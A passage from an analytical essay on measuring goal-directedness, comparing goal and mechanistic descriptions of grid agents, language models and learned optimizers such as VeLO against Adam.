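Without some penalty for complexity, the device side could always win with a table that lists exactly what the system did. In the general theory, a description that takes ℓ bits to write down therefore gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A description that is ten bits longer than another must give the observed behaviour 1,024 times the probability to score equally. The penalty applies only once, so a long description can still win if it predicts better over a long enough run, but the penalty may be large. A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, written out in full, starts with a penalty of about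 22,000 nats.

Orseau and colleagues use this to explain why a thermostat is a borderline case. The mechanistic description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as long as the goal description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrast the thermostat with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Its mechanism is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while its goal is to win at Go. So a goal description can be much simpler than a mechanistic one even for a purely reactive system.

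The length of the goal alone cannot settle whether the agent or the device description is better. "It wants to win at Go" is short only if the work of finding good moves is left out. In the general theory, a device description can include a planning program and then name the goal, so it never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalizes computing time. The agent description might then always win, because its planning time is not counted, so they suggest penalizing the length of the goal more heavily to compensate.

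### The grid-world scores

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle around the grid and compared goal and mechanistic descriptions of its path.

A device could react only to the type of cell in front of it and its own last move, which gave 24 possible situations. The device mixture had to learn the habit for each situation. It gave the first move in a new situation a probability of ¼, and if the same move kept following, its probability rose to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. This replaced the explicit length penalty, since the mixture had more to learn when a device had many habits. The agent mixture had only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, it modelled the triangle as taking a best step towards the balloon with some unknown probability, and averaged over the possible values.

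| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Nearly 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Nearly 1 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Nearly 0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Nearly 1 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

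The scores are negative log likelihoods in nats. For the straight path, the agent side scores 6.85 nats lower than the device side, which makes it about 940 times as probable. For the circles, the agent side does worse than random guessing, which would score only 34.7 nats for 25 choices among four moves.

The wall-following result is less informative than it looks. Orseau and colleagues say that an observer might be tempted to describe this path as "it wants to avoid walls", and that a simple reaction, turning when a wall is in front, removes the temptation. But avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The score of 45.55 shows that wanting a balloon explains the path badly, which nobody would have doubted. (The published probability for this run also doesn't match the two scores, although "agent" is extremely improbable either way.)

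The path towards two balloons counts as an agent's or a device's depending on whether the researchers include changing goals in their list. If the goal can change during the run, with a small penalty in probability, the agent score is 30.30. If the goal has to stay fixed, the agent score is 92.14 and the device score is much better.

Another limitation is that the probability only compares the two descriptions with each other. The formula gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device, but random guessing would take 138.6 nats, fewer than either description. A researcher should also report the score for random guessing, so that a bad description doesn't look good merely because the other is worse.

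### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does.

A goal alone doesn't say how good the system is at reaching it. For each level of average utility that a system could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random way of behaving that reaches it. This is the maximum entropy policy, and it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. They then choose the level that predicts the real system best:

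MEG = max over π* of E[ Σ ( ln π*(D | inputs) − ln(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, each with n options. π* is any of the maximum entropy policies, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. With only one decision, π* gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β is adjustable. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain.

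Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side at random. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation is as follows:

1. Set the utility to +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy then predicts a move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).
2. Choose the β that fits best. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the predicted probability 0.8.
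3. Average the log of the predicted probabilities: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the result for guessing, ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats.

For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average in step 3 approaches 0 as β grows, so its score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Ten such choices could score up to 6.9, so we can't directly compare scores from problems of different sizes.

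The value of β can also be negative, in which case the policy favours the worst option. A mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time fits β = −ln 2 and scores 0.19. One that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69, as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and reliably missing the cheese is no more accidental than reliably finding it. They also mention a simple correction: make the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. Anyone scoring an optimizer for low loss would need this correction, because otherwise a rule that reliably raises the loss would score as high as one that reliably lowers it.

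A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, scores zero for the goal of getting cheese, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. It finds the cheese half the time, and no value of β makes the cheese goal predict its moves better than guessing. This is a good result, because a fixed script shouldn't count as pursuing cheese. But the same mouse scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables matters a great deal. If the set of allowed goals is rich enough, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions.

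They also tested MEG in a small grid with a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made its moves more random, the score fell towards zero. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they used the method to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal predicted this better.

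However, MEG leaves out the mechanistic description. Suppose the mouse has one reflex, which turns it towards the smell of cheese. If the reflex never fails, the mouse scores 0.69. Any other mouse that always finds the cheese gets the same score, however complicated its reasoning. A high score therefore shows that the goal predicts better than guessing, but not that it predicts better than the reflex, so a separate comparison with a device model is necessary.

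Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, also compare a policy with a random baseline, but use a different ratio. It is the probability of getting the policy by picking a random reward and solving for a nearly optimal policy, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a policy at random. A trained classifier estimates the ratio. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from a reward, and the prior odds were even, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In their language-model experiments, the classifier instead used internal activations to distinguish models fine-tuned on the loss at one or ten random tokens from models fine-tuned on the loss at every token. That difference may reflect the training signal more than goals.

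### Does the score belong to the system or the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods measures an objective property. One of their objections is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat it now or later, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to any goal gives another goal, and the observed behaviour may fit both. This is Scheffler's problem of rival goals again, and a formula doesn't remove it. A researcher can vary the cheese, but there will always be further conditions to vary.

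They also describe cases in which random and optimal behaviour coincide. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so moving at random is optimal. The same is true if a stone replaces the mouse, since a stone cannot move, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero when a system cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such cases, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed.

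This objection is weak if we read MEG as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend. A zero then means that the experiment could not have revealed a goal, whether or not there was one. The problem is serious only if someone reports the zero as proof that there is no goal, and they can easily avoid it by reporting the highest score the experiment allowed.

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is that a score measures the fit between a formal model and a system, not something in the system itself. Looking inside doesn't help, in their view, because systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal states. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers trained on the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. That is a fair warning about raw weights, but it doesn't show that activations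 are equally uninformative. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the type of classifier might be to blame.

A follower of Dennett can agree that the score measures fit but deny that this makes it subjective. Whether a description of the dots is shorter than 900 bits also depends on the description, but once it is written down, its length is not a matter of opinion. Likewise, two researchers who use the same goals, devices and data will get the same score. Goals of different grain, such as "it wants cheese" and "it wants this cheese", can both be real patterns, like those of Jones and Brown. One will predict better if some experiment would separate them, but if no possible experiment would, the follower of Dennett sees nothing further to find out.

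Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage of "True Believers" in which Dennett compares an Earthling, who predicts people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who can use only physics. The Earthling's predictions come true by such indirect routes that they would seem marvellous to anyone without the intentional stance. Dennett concludes that human affairs contain real patterns that persist despite physical disturbances. On this view, a goal description is economical because the pattern persists across many different physical paths, so a single goal covers them all.

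The researcher still has to choose the goals, mechanisms and penalties, because the data don't determine them. Orseau and colleagues classified the path between the balloons as a device's, but as an agent's once they allowed the goal to change. It is sensible to fix these choices before looking at the behaviour, and then to check whether the result survives reasonable changes to them. If a slightly different list of goals reverses the result, the result mostly reflects the choice of list.

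### Separating willingness from ability

The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time might not care much about cheese, or it might always follow its sense of smell, which is wrong one time in five. In the second case, it scores 0.19 if we treat the position of the cheese as its input, but 0.69 if we treat the smell as its input, because it makes the best possible use of the smell. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of interest in the cheese.

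Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions, and R_c is the best performance possible with the system's abilities. A score of 1 means the system uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task badly. A score above 1 means the researchers misjudged its abilities.

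The hard part is finding R_c. Everitt and colleagues break a task into subtasks, test each one separately, and simulate how well the system would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in the separate tests. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, then use its errors to simulate the choice of blocks.

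With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair about 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's errors on the separate test imply that it could reach 17.2 cm, but its towers average 16.1 cm. Its score is (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15), or 0.5. The model achieved only half of the improvement over random that its measuring skill allowed, although it looks fairly good when judged by height alone.

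Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which supports the idea that the score measures something stable, at least for models of that generation on tasks with blocks.

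The method assumes that the model can plan how the subtasks fit together. If it can't, poor planning will look like unwillingness. The method also assumes that the model uses more of its ability on the short subtasks than on the whole task. If it underperforms equally on both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and give it a high score. The score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and skipping measurements may serve those aims well. For a system without motives, "unwillingness" means a gap between its performance on the parts and on the whole, which could have many causes.

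Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, address the same problem by also looking inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, navigate to a target square in a fully visible grid. It made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task rather than to incidental features of how the grid was presented.

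Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the target, the model collected it and succeeded every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key, it collected the key in about 67% of runs and reached the target slightly less often than on the same grids without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). The description "it aims at the target" predicts most of the behaviour in the first two settings but not the direction of the mistakes. A learned habit of going to keys would predict that direction, but the experiment doesn't show that such a habit is the cause.

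They also trained probes, small networks trained to read information from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the target were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Some moves that look like a failure to pursue the target may therefore be sensible given an inaccurate map, but nobody could tell this from the path alone.

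## Which description predicts the optimizers better

A description of an optimizer's goal can predict its final loss well and its next step badly, so comparing descriptions requires specifying what they should predict. For an update rule, the obvious candidates are the next update, the response to a new disturbance, and the loss at the end of a run.

We can compare three descriptions of an optimizer. The goal description is "it lowers the loss", which for a single update means that each parameter moves against its gradient. The exact mechanism is the optimizer's formula or, for a learned rule, its frozen weights. The third description is a short approximation of the mechanism, such as "it uses momentum and takes smaller steps later on". All three may use the same inputs, including the gradients.

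### What an exact prediction costs

The code determines the next update, so no description can predict that update more accurately than the exact mechanism. The only advantage another description can have here is that it is shorter.

Suppose a parameter moves downhill on 90% of steps, and we want to predict the direction of each step. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 results in a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats per step. The goal description gives "downhill" a probability of 0.9, so its average log loss is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325 nats per step, which is 0.368 lower than chance. An exact rule predicts every step with certainty, so its log loss is zero. But the exact rule takes longer to state, so it is the better description only if its advantage of 0.325 nats per step, added up over all the steps, exceeds its extra length in nats.

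If Adam's formulas take 200 bits (139 nats) more to state than the goal, Adam's exact rule makes up for the extra length after about 426 predictions. For a learned rule, suppose the network has 5,000 weights of 32 bits each, or 160,000 bits in total. The network makes up for that length after about 341,000 predictions. Each optimizer step allows one prediction per parameter, so this takes about 40 steps on the toy classifier, which has 8,577 parameters.

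The result changes with how often the goal description is right:

| Steps downhill | Goal description saves per prediction | 200 bits repaid after | 160,000 bits repaid after | Steps on 8,577 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 nats | 206 predictions | 165,000 predictions | 19 |
| 90% | 0.368 nats | 426 predictions | 341,000 predictions | 40 |
| 99% | 0.637 nats | 2,475 predictions | 1,980,000 predictions | 231 |

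A short approximate mechanism can beat both the goal and the exact network. If two extra numbers, 64 bits in total, raise the share of directions predicted correctly from 90% to 98%, the mechanism overtakes the goal after about 195 predictions. The exact network overtakes the mechanism only after about 1.13 million predictions, or 132 steps on the toy classifier.

The figure of 40 steps depends most on treating the parameters as independent. If all 8,577 parameters move uphill together on the same 10% of steps, a slightly better goal description could include one indicator per step for whether they move uphill. It would then lose only 0.325 nats per step for the whole network, and the learned rule would need 341,000 steps to catch up. Real optimizers probably fall between these two cases, since parameters share a loss surface but have different gradients.

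Predicting only directions favours the goal description, because "downhill" doesn't specify how far each update goes. If we also had to predict each update's size, from 1,000 equally likely options, the exact rule would gain a further 6.9 nats per prediction and offset its 160,000-bit description length in under two steps.

The weights can also be described more briefly. The instruction "meta-train a network on this task with these settings and this random seed" would be much shorter than a list of 5,000 weights and could in principle reproduce them. But anyone using it would have to repeat hours of meta-training before making the first prediction.

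Once the gradient is known, computing time favors predicting from the mechanism. Running Adam or a small network for one step takes almost no time, whereas following every cell of Dennett's chess-playing Game of Life takes far longer.

Adam can step uphill because it averages past gradients. Suppose a parameter has had ten gradients of +1, and every gradient after that is −1. At the default settings, Adam still moves by 0.71α in the old direction after the first reversed gradient. It takes four steps in the wrong direction before turning round on the fifth. The goal description predicts downhill steps, so it gets all four wrong. The approximate rule "move against the average of the last ten gradients" gets all four right, but on the fifth the average is zero and the rule predicts no direction. So a much shorter description gives most of the predictive advantage that Adam's full update rule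 has over the goal description.

### Mechanisms inside the gradient-only networks

Nobody knows in advance whether a learned rule has such a short description. Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for one in their four gradient-only networks, which they had meta-trained on linear regression, the Rosenbrock valley, the toy classifier and the digit classifier. Each training run lasted 200 steps. Only the digit task had noisy gradients, which came from batches of 100 images.

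They first plotted the update function by freezing the network's state, feeding in gradients of different sizes, and recording the resulting updates. Gradient descent gives a straight line, which is steeper when the learning rate is higher. Momentum shifts the line up or down depending on the stored velocity, and RMSProp, a relative of Adam, changes its slope. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. A learned network with many state variables still produces only one curve for each frozen state, so it is easy to compare with these methods.

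The second tool, linearization, deals with how the state changes:

1. Hold the gradient at zero and search for a fixed point, a state s* that the network stays in. The search minimizes ½‖F(s, 0) − s‖², where F is the network's transition.
2. Close to s*, replace the network with a linear approximation, F(s, g) ≈ s* + J(s − s*) + bg. The matrix J gives the effect of a small change in each state variable on all of them at the next step, and b gives the effect of the gradient.
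3. Rewrite the state in terms of the eigenvectors of J, the directions that J only stretches or shrinks. The equations then separate, with one for each direction j:

vⱼ ← βⱼvⱼ + αⱼg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the momentum rule. Each direction has its own velocity, which decays by a factor βⱼ at each step. After ten steps, a direction with β = 0.95 retains 60% of a gradient's effect and one with β = 0.5 retains 0.1%, so only the first works as a memory of past gradients.

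The approximation is useful only if the network spends time near its fixed points, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that it does. On the first three tasks, the states converged to a single fixed point in every run, and one or two directions accounted for the momentum. In the digit network, the states ended up at different places along a line of fixed points, and several directions acted like momentum at once.

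Partway through meta-training on linear regression, one network behaved almost exactly like momentum. It performed as well as tuned momentum, and a single direction dominated its behaviour. The values of β and α in that direction matched the best settings for momentum, which the researchers could also derive mathematically. Running that direction without the rest of the network gave almost identical results, so these two values predicted the network's behaviour about as well as all its weights did. With more meta-training, the network began to beat momentum, and the two values no longer fully described it.

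The researchers found four other mechanisms:

- All four networks respond less than proportionally to large gradients. The Rosenbrock network relies on this heavily, whereas the linear regression network mostly stays in the range where its response is a straight line. In the digit network, the curve bends back, so a very large gradient produces a smaller update than a moderately large one.
- After several large gradients in a row, the networks lower their learning rate, and when gradients are small they raise it. Adam and RMSProp have a similar effect but achieve it by division. The first three networks do it by moving to a different part of their state space, where the update function is shallower. The digit network does it by moving along its line of fixed points.
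- The linear regression and digit networks have a learning-rate schedule that runs without any gradient. Given only zeros, the state keeps changing in a way that leaves the parameters alone but raises the learning rate at first and then lowers it. The other two networks have no clear schedule.
- The digit network uses different learning rates for different parts of the classifier. The rates are lower for biases (the constants added in each layer) than for weights, and higher in later layers.

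The third item shows a limit of the zero-gradient test from the feedback section. These two networks contain a clock, but their updates on zero gradients alone would not reveal it.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues are cautious about the fourth. The biases also had larger gradients, and the network may be responding to this or to another difference between layers, so they call the findings "correlative, not causal". They also say they lack an overall picture of how the mechanisms work together and don't know what the bend in the digit network's curve is for. The bend appeared consistently across meta-training runs with different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

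Once the network is frozen, the list of mechanisms predicts its updates in more detail than the goal of low loss does, and the goal gives no reason to expect the backward bend. The goal is still useful for predicting what sort of network meta-training will probably produce, since we should expect a system built for low loss to have momentum, clipping and schedules.

### Short equations for learned rules

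In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to find an equation that predicts the numerical value of the next update, which a list of mechanisms doesn't do. They recorded the inputs and outputs of learned rules, then used a search program that mutates candidate equations and keeps those that are simple and fit well. The equations could use the latest 20 gradients.

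The program was first tested on known update rules, and it recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with β = 0.6, it gave past gradients the weights 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12; the true values are 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and 0.13. Its momentum equation accounted for 97% of the variation in the updates (R² = 0.97). For Adam, R² was only 0.89, and the equation contained some terms that don't belong in Adam's rule.

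One of the equations they extracted from a learned rule of the Andrychowicz type was:

Δx = 0.013 · e^(−0.835 asinh t) · [erfc(sinh gₜ + Σ cᵢ tanh gₜ₋ᵢ) − 1]

The sum runs over the latest 20 gradients and works like momentum. The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0, so the square bracket lies between 1 and −1 and acts as clipping. The part in front depends only on the step number t and limits the update to 0.013 at the start and to about 0.00016 by step 100. These are three of the mechanisms that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found by a different method, which makes both results more believable.

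The best learned rule in the study also received Adam-like averages as inputs. The equation fitted to it had an R² of 0.88, leaving 12% of the variation unexplained. Some of that gap may come from the program that searched for the equation, because it did hardly any better on Adam, whose formula is known. Zheng and colleagues also scored the complexity of the equation each rule needed. Rules that saw only raw gradients scored 183 or more, and the one with Adam-like inputs scored 67. Someone who already has Adam's formulas therefore needs less extra description for that rule, although the scores don't count the length of those formulas.

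*Discovered Policy Optimisation* did something similar with a learned rule for reinforcement learning, where the model is an agent that learns from rewards. It meta-learned one component of the training method, analyzed what that component had learned, and used the analysis to write a closed-form algorithm. Here too, a short mechanism captured much of what was useful in the learned one.

Other learned update rules are harder to summarize. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a method that meta-learns an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict. A later paper, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), reports that the predictions in its discovered rule identify important features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices will be.

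This suggests a goal more strongly than anything in the gradient-only networks does, because a system aiming at high reward would benefit from knowing when a large reward is coming. But hand-designed reinforcement learning methods also predict future reward, so such a prediction doesn't distinguish a learned rule from a hand-designed one. Knowing what the predictions correlate with also doesn't reveal the mechanism, and nobody could calculate the rule's next update from it. The results of Oh and colleagues therefore leave open whether a goal or a short mechanism better predicts what their rule does.

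### Predicting the response to a disturbance

The mechanisms in the gradient-only networks give definite predictions for two disturbances marked untested in the persistence table. The first is multiplying the loss by a constant. The goal description predicts no important change, because the minimum stays in the same place.

Because of clipping, enlarging the loss should change the updates less than shrinking it does. Take a simple rule with the update −0.01 tanh(g), where the gradient g is 0.5. Multiplying the loss by 100 raises the gradient to 50 but makes the update only 2.2 times larger, while dividing the loss by 100 makes the update 92 times smaller. The real networks also raise their learning rate when gradients are small, which should offset part of the second effect, but we should still expect them to work better with an enlarged loss than with a shrunken one. The digit network may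 be an exception, since very large gradients fall on the part of its curve that bends back.

In the second disturbance, the minimum jumps to a new position. The goal description again predicts that the rule will recover, whenever the jump occurs. The schedule description predicts that recovery depends on when the jump occurs. Suppose the step size starts at 0.1 and falls by 3% per step, on a parabola with h = 1. If the minimum jumps at step 10, the rule eventually removes all but 8% of the new error. If it jumps at step 100, 85% of the error remains, however long the run continues.

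The equation that Zheng and colleagues extracted makes an even stronger prediction. If it still holds that late in a run, it limits a parameter's total movement between steps 100 and 200 to 0.011. A parameter that jumped by 1 at step 100 could therefore recover only about 1% of the distance by step 200.

The networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues make a good test of this because only two of the four have a clear schedule. Those two should recover worse from late jumps than from early ones, while the Rosenbrock and toy-classifier networks should recover about equally well from both. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured the schedules with no gradients coming in, and large gradients after a jump might move a network into a different state. Anyone with the exact weights could settle this by running the network with the new gradients.

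The goal description is useful for smaller and more familiar disturbances. If someone trains the same classifier from a different random start, it correctly predicts that the loss will fall, and there is little reason to calculate eigenvalues. An equation fitted to one kind of task may even do worse than the goal description on another kind, because the fit isn't guaranteed to hold outside the data. But the goal description can't be used to predict where it will fail, while the short mechanism indicates which disturbances should cause trouble and in which direction.

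### Predicting the final loss

The exact mechanism loses its main advantage when we use it to predict the final loss. To apply it, we would need the gradient at every step, which we could get only by training the model. That run would already give us the final loss, so the prediction would save no work.

A short description of the mechanism can also predict a whole run badly. On a fixed parabola, gradient descent diverges when the step size α times the curvature h is above 2. But in a real model the curvature changes as the parameters change. In the loss ½yx², for example, the parameter y is itself the curvature in the x direction. If α = 0.1 and the run starts at x = 1 and y = 21, then αy starts at 2.1.

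The fixed-parabola rule predicts that the loss will grow forever. The loss does grow at first, from 10.5 to about 33 at step ten, while x swings from side to side. But the swings also produce a gradient that pushes y down. Once y is below 20, the swings shrink, and by step 50 the loss is about 0.001. "It will reach a low loss" was the better prediction here, even though the fixed-parabola rule predicts each early change in x quite accurately.

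A better mechanistic description would ignore which side x is on and track y and the size of the swings. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) develops this idea for hand-designed optimizers on neural networks. A central flow is a smooth path that models the optimizer's average position over time, including how the oscillations affect where the run goes. The paper reports that these flows accurately predict long-term training trajectories.

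A description can therefore leave out the individual updates and still be mechanistic, so good long-run predictions don't have to come from a goal. But the researchers say that computing a central flow takes a lot of processing power and is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. The flows become less accurate at high learning rates, generally work better with squared-error losses than with the usual classification loss, and may fail on networks with ReLU units. Nobody can use a central flow to forecast the final loss of a large language model.

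Distilled equations also predict the final loss fairly well. Zheng and colleagues fitted equations to learned rules on one digit classifier, then used both the rules and the equations to train a deeper classifier. The best rule reached an average loss of 0.08 and its equation 0.09. Three other rules ended within 0.02 of their equations. The exception was a rule that reached 0.19 while its equation reached 0.33, although both figures varied a lot between runs. An equation that misses 12% of the variation in the updates can therefore still roughly predict the final loss.

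The goal description can predict how losses should be ordered, but not their values, since "low" could mean 0.08 or 0.33. For example, a rule aiming at low final loss should do at least as well with more steps as with fewer. VeLO makes it possible to test this because the user tells it how many steps it has.

### VeLO and the announced number of steps

The best case for a goal description is how VeLO uses the announced length of a run. Its loss drops sharply just before the end of each run, which Metz and colleagues see as intelligent use of this information. The short description "it aims at low loss at the announced end" predicts the drop. It also covers very different kinds of models, for which VeLO's step sizes differ by orders of magnitude. This is close to what Bennett asked for, a goal that groups together cases with little in common mechanically.

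VeLO also copes with very short runs. Metz and colleagues trained small language models on the same number of examples in larger and larger batches, so that the shortest run had only eight updates. VeLO did much better than Adam and two forms of gradient descent, even though they tuned the learning rates of all three for each batch size. A rule that makes good use of both eight steps and 10,000 looks as though it is planning around the number of steps it has. But they describe no other tuning of the baselines, so a well-chosen learning-rate schedule might close some of the gap.

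Rezk and colleagues tested the announced number directly. They estimated how many steps VeLO could complete in the time the benchmark allowed, and told it either that number or 75% of it. The final training losses in the time-limited runs were:

| Workload | Told 100% | Told 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.0862 | 0.1445 |
| Medical scans | 0.2737 | 0.2763 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.1232 | 0.1236 |
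| Molecular graphs | 0.0164 | 0.0180 |

The ordering matches the goal description's prediction on all four workloads, although the differences on scans and clicks are within the variation between runs.

The lower number also helped VeLO reach the benchmark's target for training loss on one task and kept it from doing so on another. On advertisement clicks, VeLO reached the target in 6,088 seconds when given 75%, but didn't reach it within the allowed 11,387 seconds when given 100%. On molecular graphs, it reached the target in 13,215 seconds when given 100% and never reached it when given 75%. Rezk and colleagues say that the lower number made VeLO behave too greedily on molecular graphs and settle at a worse point.

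The click result is less solid than it seems. The target was 0.12215, and the average loss at the end of the 75% runs was 0.1236, so the loss had gone back above the target after reaching it. In runs that limited steps instead of time and used a slightly easier target, VeLO reached the target with both announced budgets, taking 4,057 steps with the smaller one and 5,252 with the larger. This is better evidence that a smaller announced budget speeds VeLO up.

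Metz and colleagues had also tried VeLO with 75% of the steps, and they present the result as a sign that it adapts. Rezk and colleagues present the same dependence on the step count as a defect, because VeLO was supposed to need no settings and this one turns out to be important. Both interpretations are reasonable, since a system that pursued low loss by a deadline would respond to the step count, and so would a system that used the step count as an ordinary setting.

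Adam with a cosine schedule has such a dial. The schedule multiplies no goal into the rule; it just makes the step size follow half a cosine wave from a peak down to a small value:

αₜ = α_min + ½(α_max − α_min)(1 + cos πp)

Here p is the fraction of the decay completed, so the user has to supply a total number of steps. Rezk and colleagues used this kind of schedule for their Adam baseline. The learning rate rose to 0.005 over the first 5% of the schedule, then followed the cosine down to 0.0001. They had to choose the length of the schedule, just as they chose the number of steps for VeLO.

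This kind of schedule can produce VeLO's pattern without any learning. Two runs of gradient descent on the earlier loss, ½x² + 0.005y², show this. Both start at x = 0 and y = 2, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the x gradient. Both use a cosine schedule that lowers the step size from 0.1 to 0, one over a budget of 1,500 steps and the other over 2,000. At step 1,500, the shorter run has finished with an average loss of about 0.0059, while the longer one is still at 0.0070. The longer run reaches 0.0039 by step 2,000, so the smaller budget gives a lower loss sooner but a higher final loss.

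So the step-budget result can't show that VeLO has a goal that scheduled Adam lacks. We could also describe scheduled Adam as "aiming at low loss by the deadline", and that description would predict the same ordering. But Adam's schedule predicts everything that description does, and also gives the size of the steps. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's step sizes rise and later fall in a similar way across tasks, as we would expect if much of its response to the deadline comes from something like a built-in schedule. The large differences between tensors show that such a schedule isn't the whole mechanism.

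Changing the noise while keeping the announced number of steps fixed would help separate the two descriptions. Late in a run, small steps are useful mainly because they reduce the effect of noisy gradients. Computing each gradient on the full dataset removes that noise, and with it the main reason for small steps. A rule that chooses its steps to lower the final loss should then keep them larger for longer, if the loss surface allows it. A rule that mostly follows the fraction of the run completed should shrink them at about the same point as before. Scheduled Adam would be the control, since the noise can't affect the cosine part of its step size.

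Very long runs count against the simple goal description. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals. With 46,000 steps, VeLO did better than the hand-tuned baseline did with 184,000. But at 200,000 steps or more, VeLO's results got worse in absolute terms. A system aiming at low final loss should do no worse with more steps, because it could train as it did in the shorter run and then stop changing the weights.

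VeLO's meta-training explains this failure better. Most of it used runs of at most 20,000 steps, and a later phase extended them to 200,000. The description "VeLO lowers the final loss on runs like those in its meta-training" therefore predicts both the success and the failure, and it is still far shorter than a list of VeLO's weights. But this description is closer to Dennett's design stance than to his intentional stance, because the added condition comes from how people built VeLO and not from a goal attributed to it.

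## If Adam passes, what does passing show?

VeLO's response to the announced number of steps looked like a sign of a goal until Adam with a cosine schedule produced the same pattern. Much the same happened with the other tests, which suggests a general argument:

1. Passing these tests is enough for an update rule to have the goal of low loss.
2. Adam passes them about as well as a learned rule does.
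3. Therefore, if a learned rule has the goal of low loss because it passes, so does Adam.

Anyone who finds it absurd to say that Adam has a goal must reject one of the first two lines of this parity argument. The argument leaves open the possibility that a learned rule has a goal Adam lacks, but the evidence for that goal would have to come from something other than these tests.

### Does Adam pass about as well?

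The gradient-only network is the fairest comparison for Adam because both receive the same input. VeLO, unlike Adam, is meta-trained and also receives the loss and the fraction of training completed, so either the meta-training or the extra inputs could explain any difference in behavior.

| Test | Difference | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed gradients | None for the gradient-only network; VeLO has a second feedback loop through the loss | Inputs |
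| Reversed gradients | Adam and the gradient-only network face the same limit; VeLO could in principle correct the error | Inputs |
| Announced number of steps | VeLO responds; Adam responds only with a schedule | Inputs |
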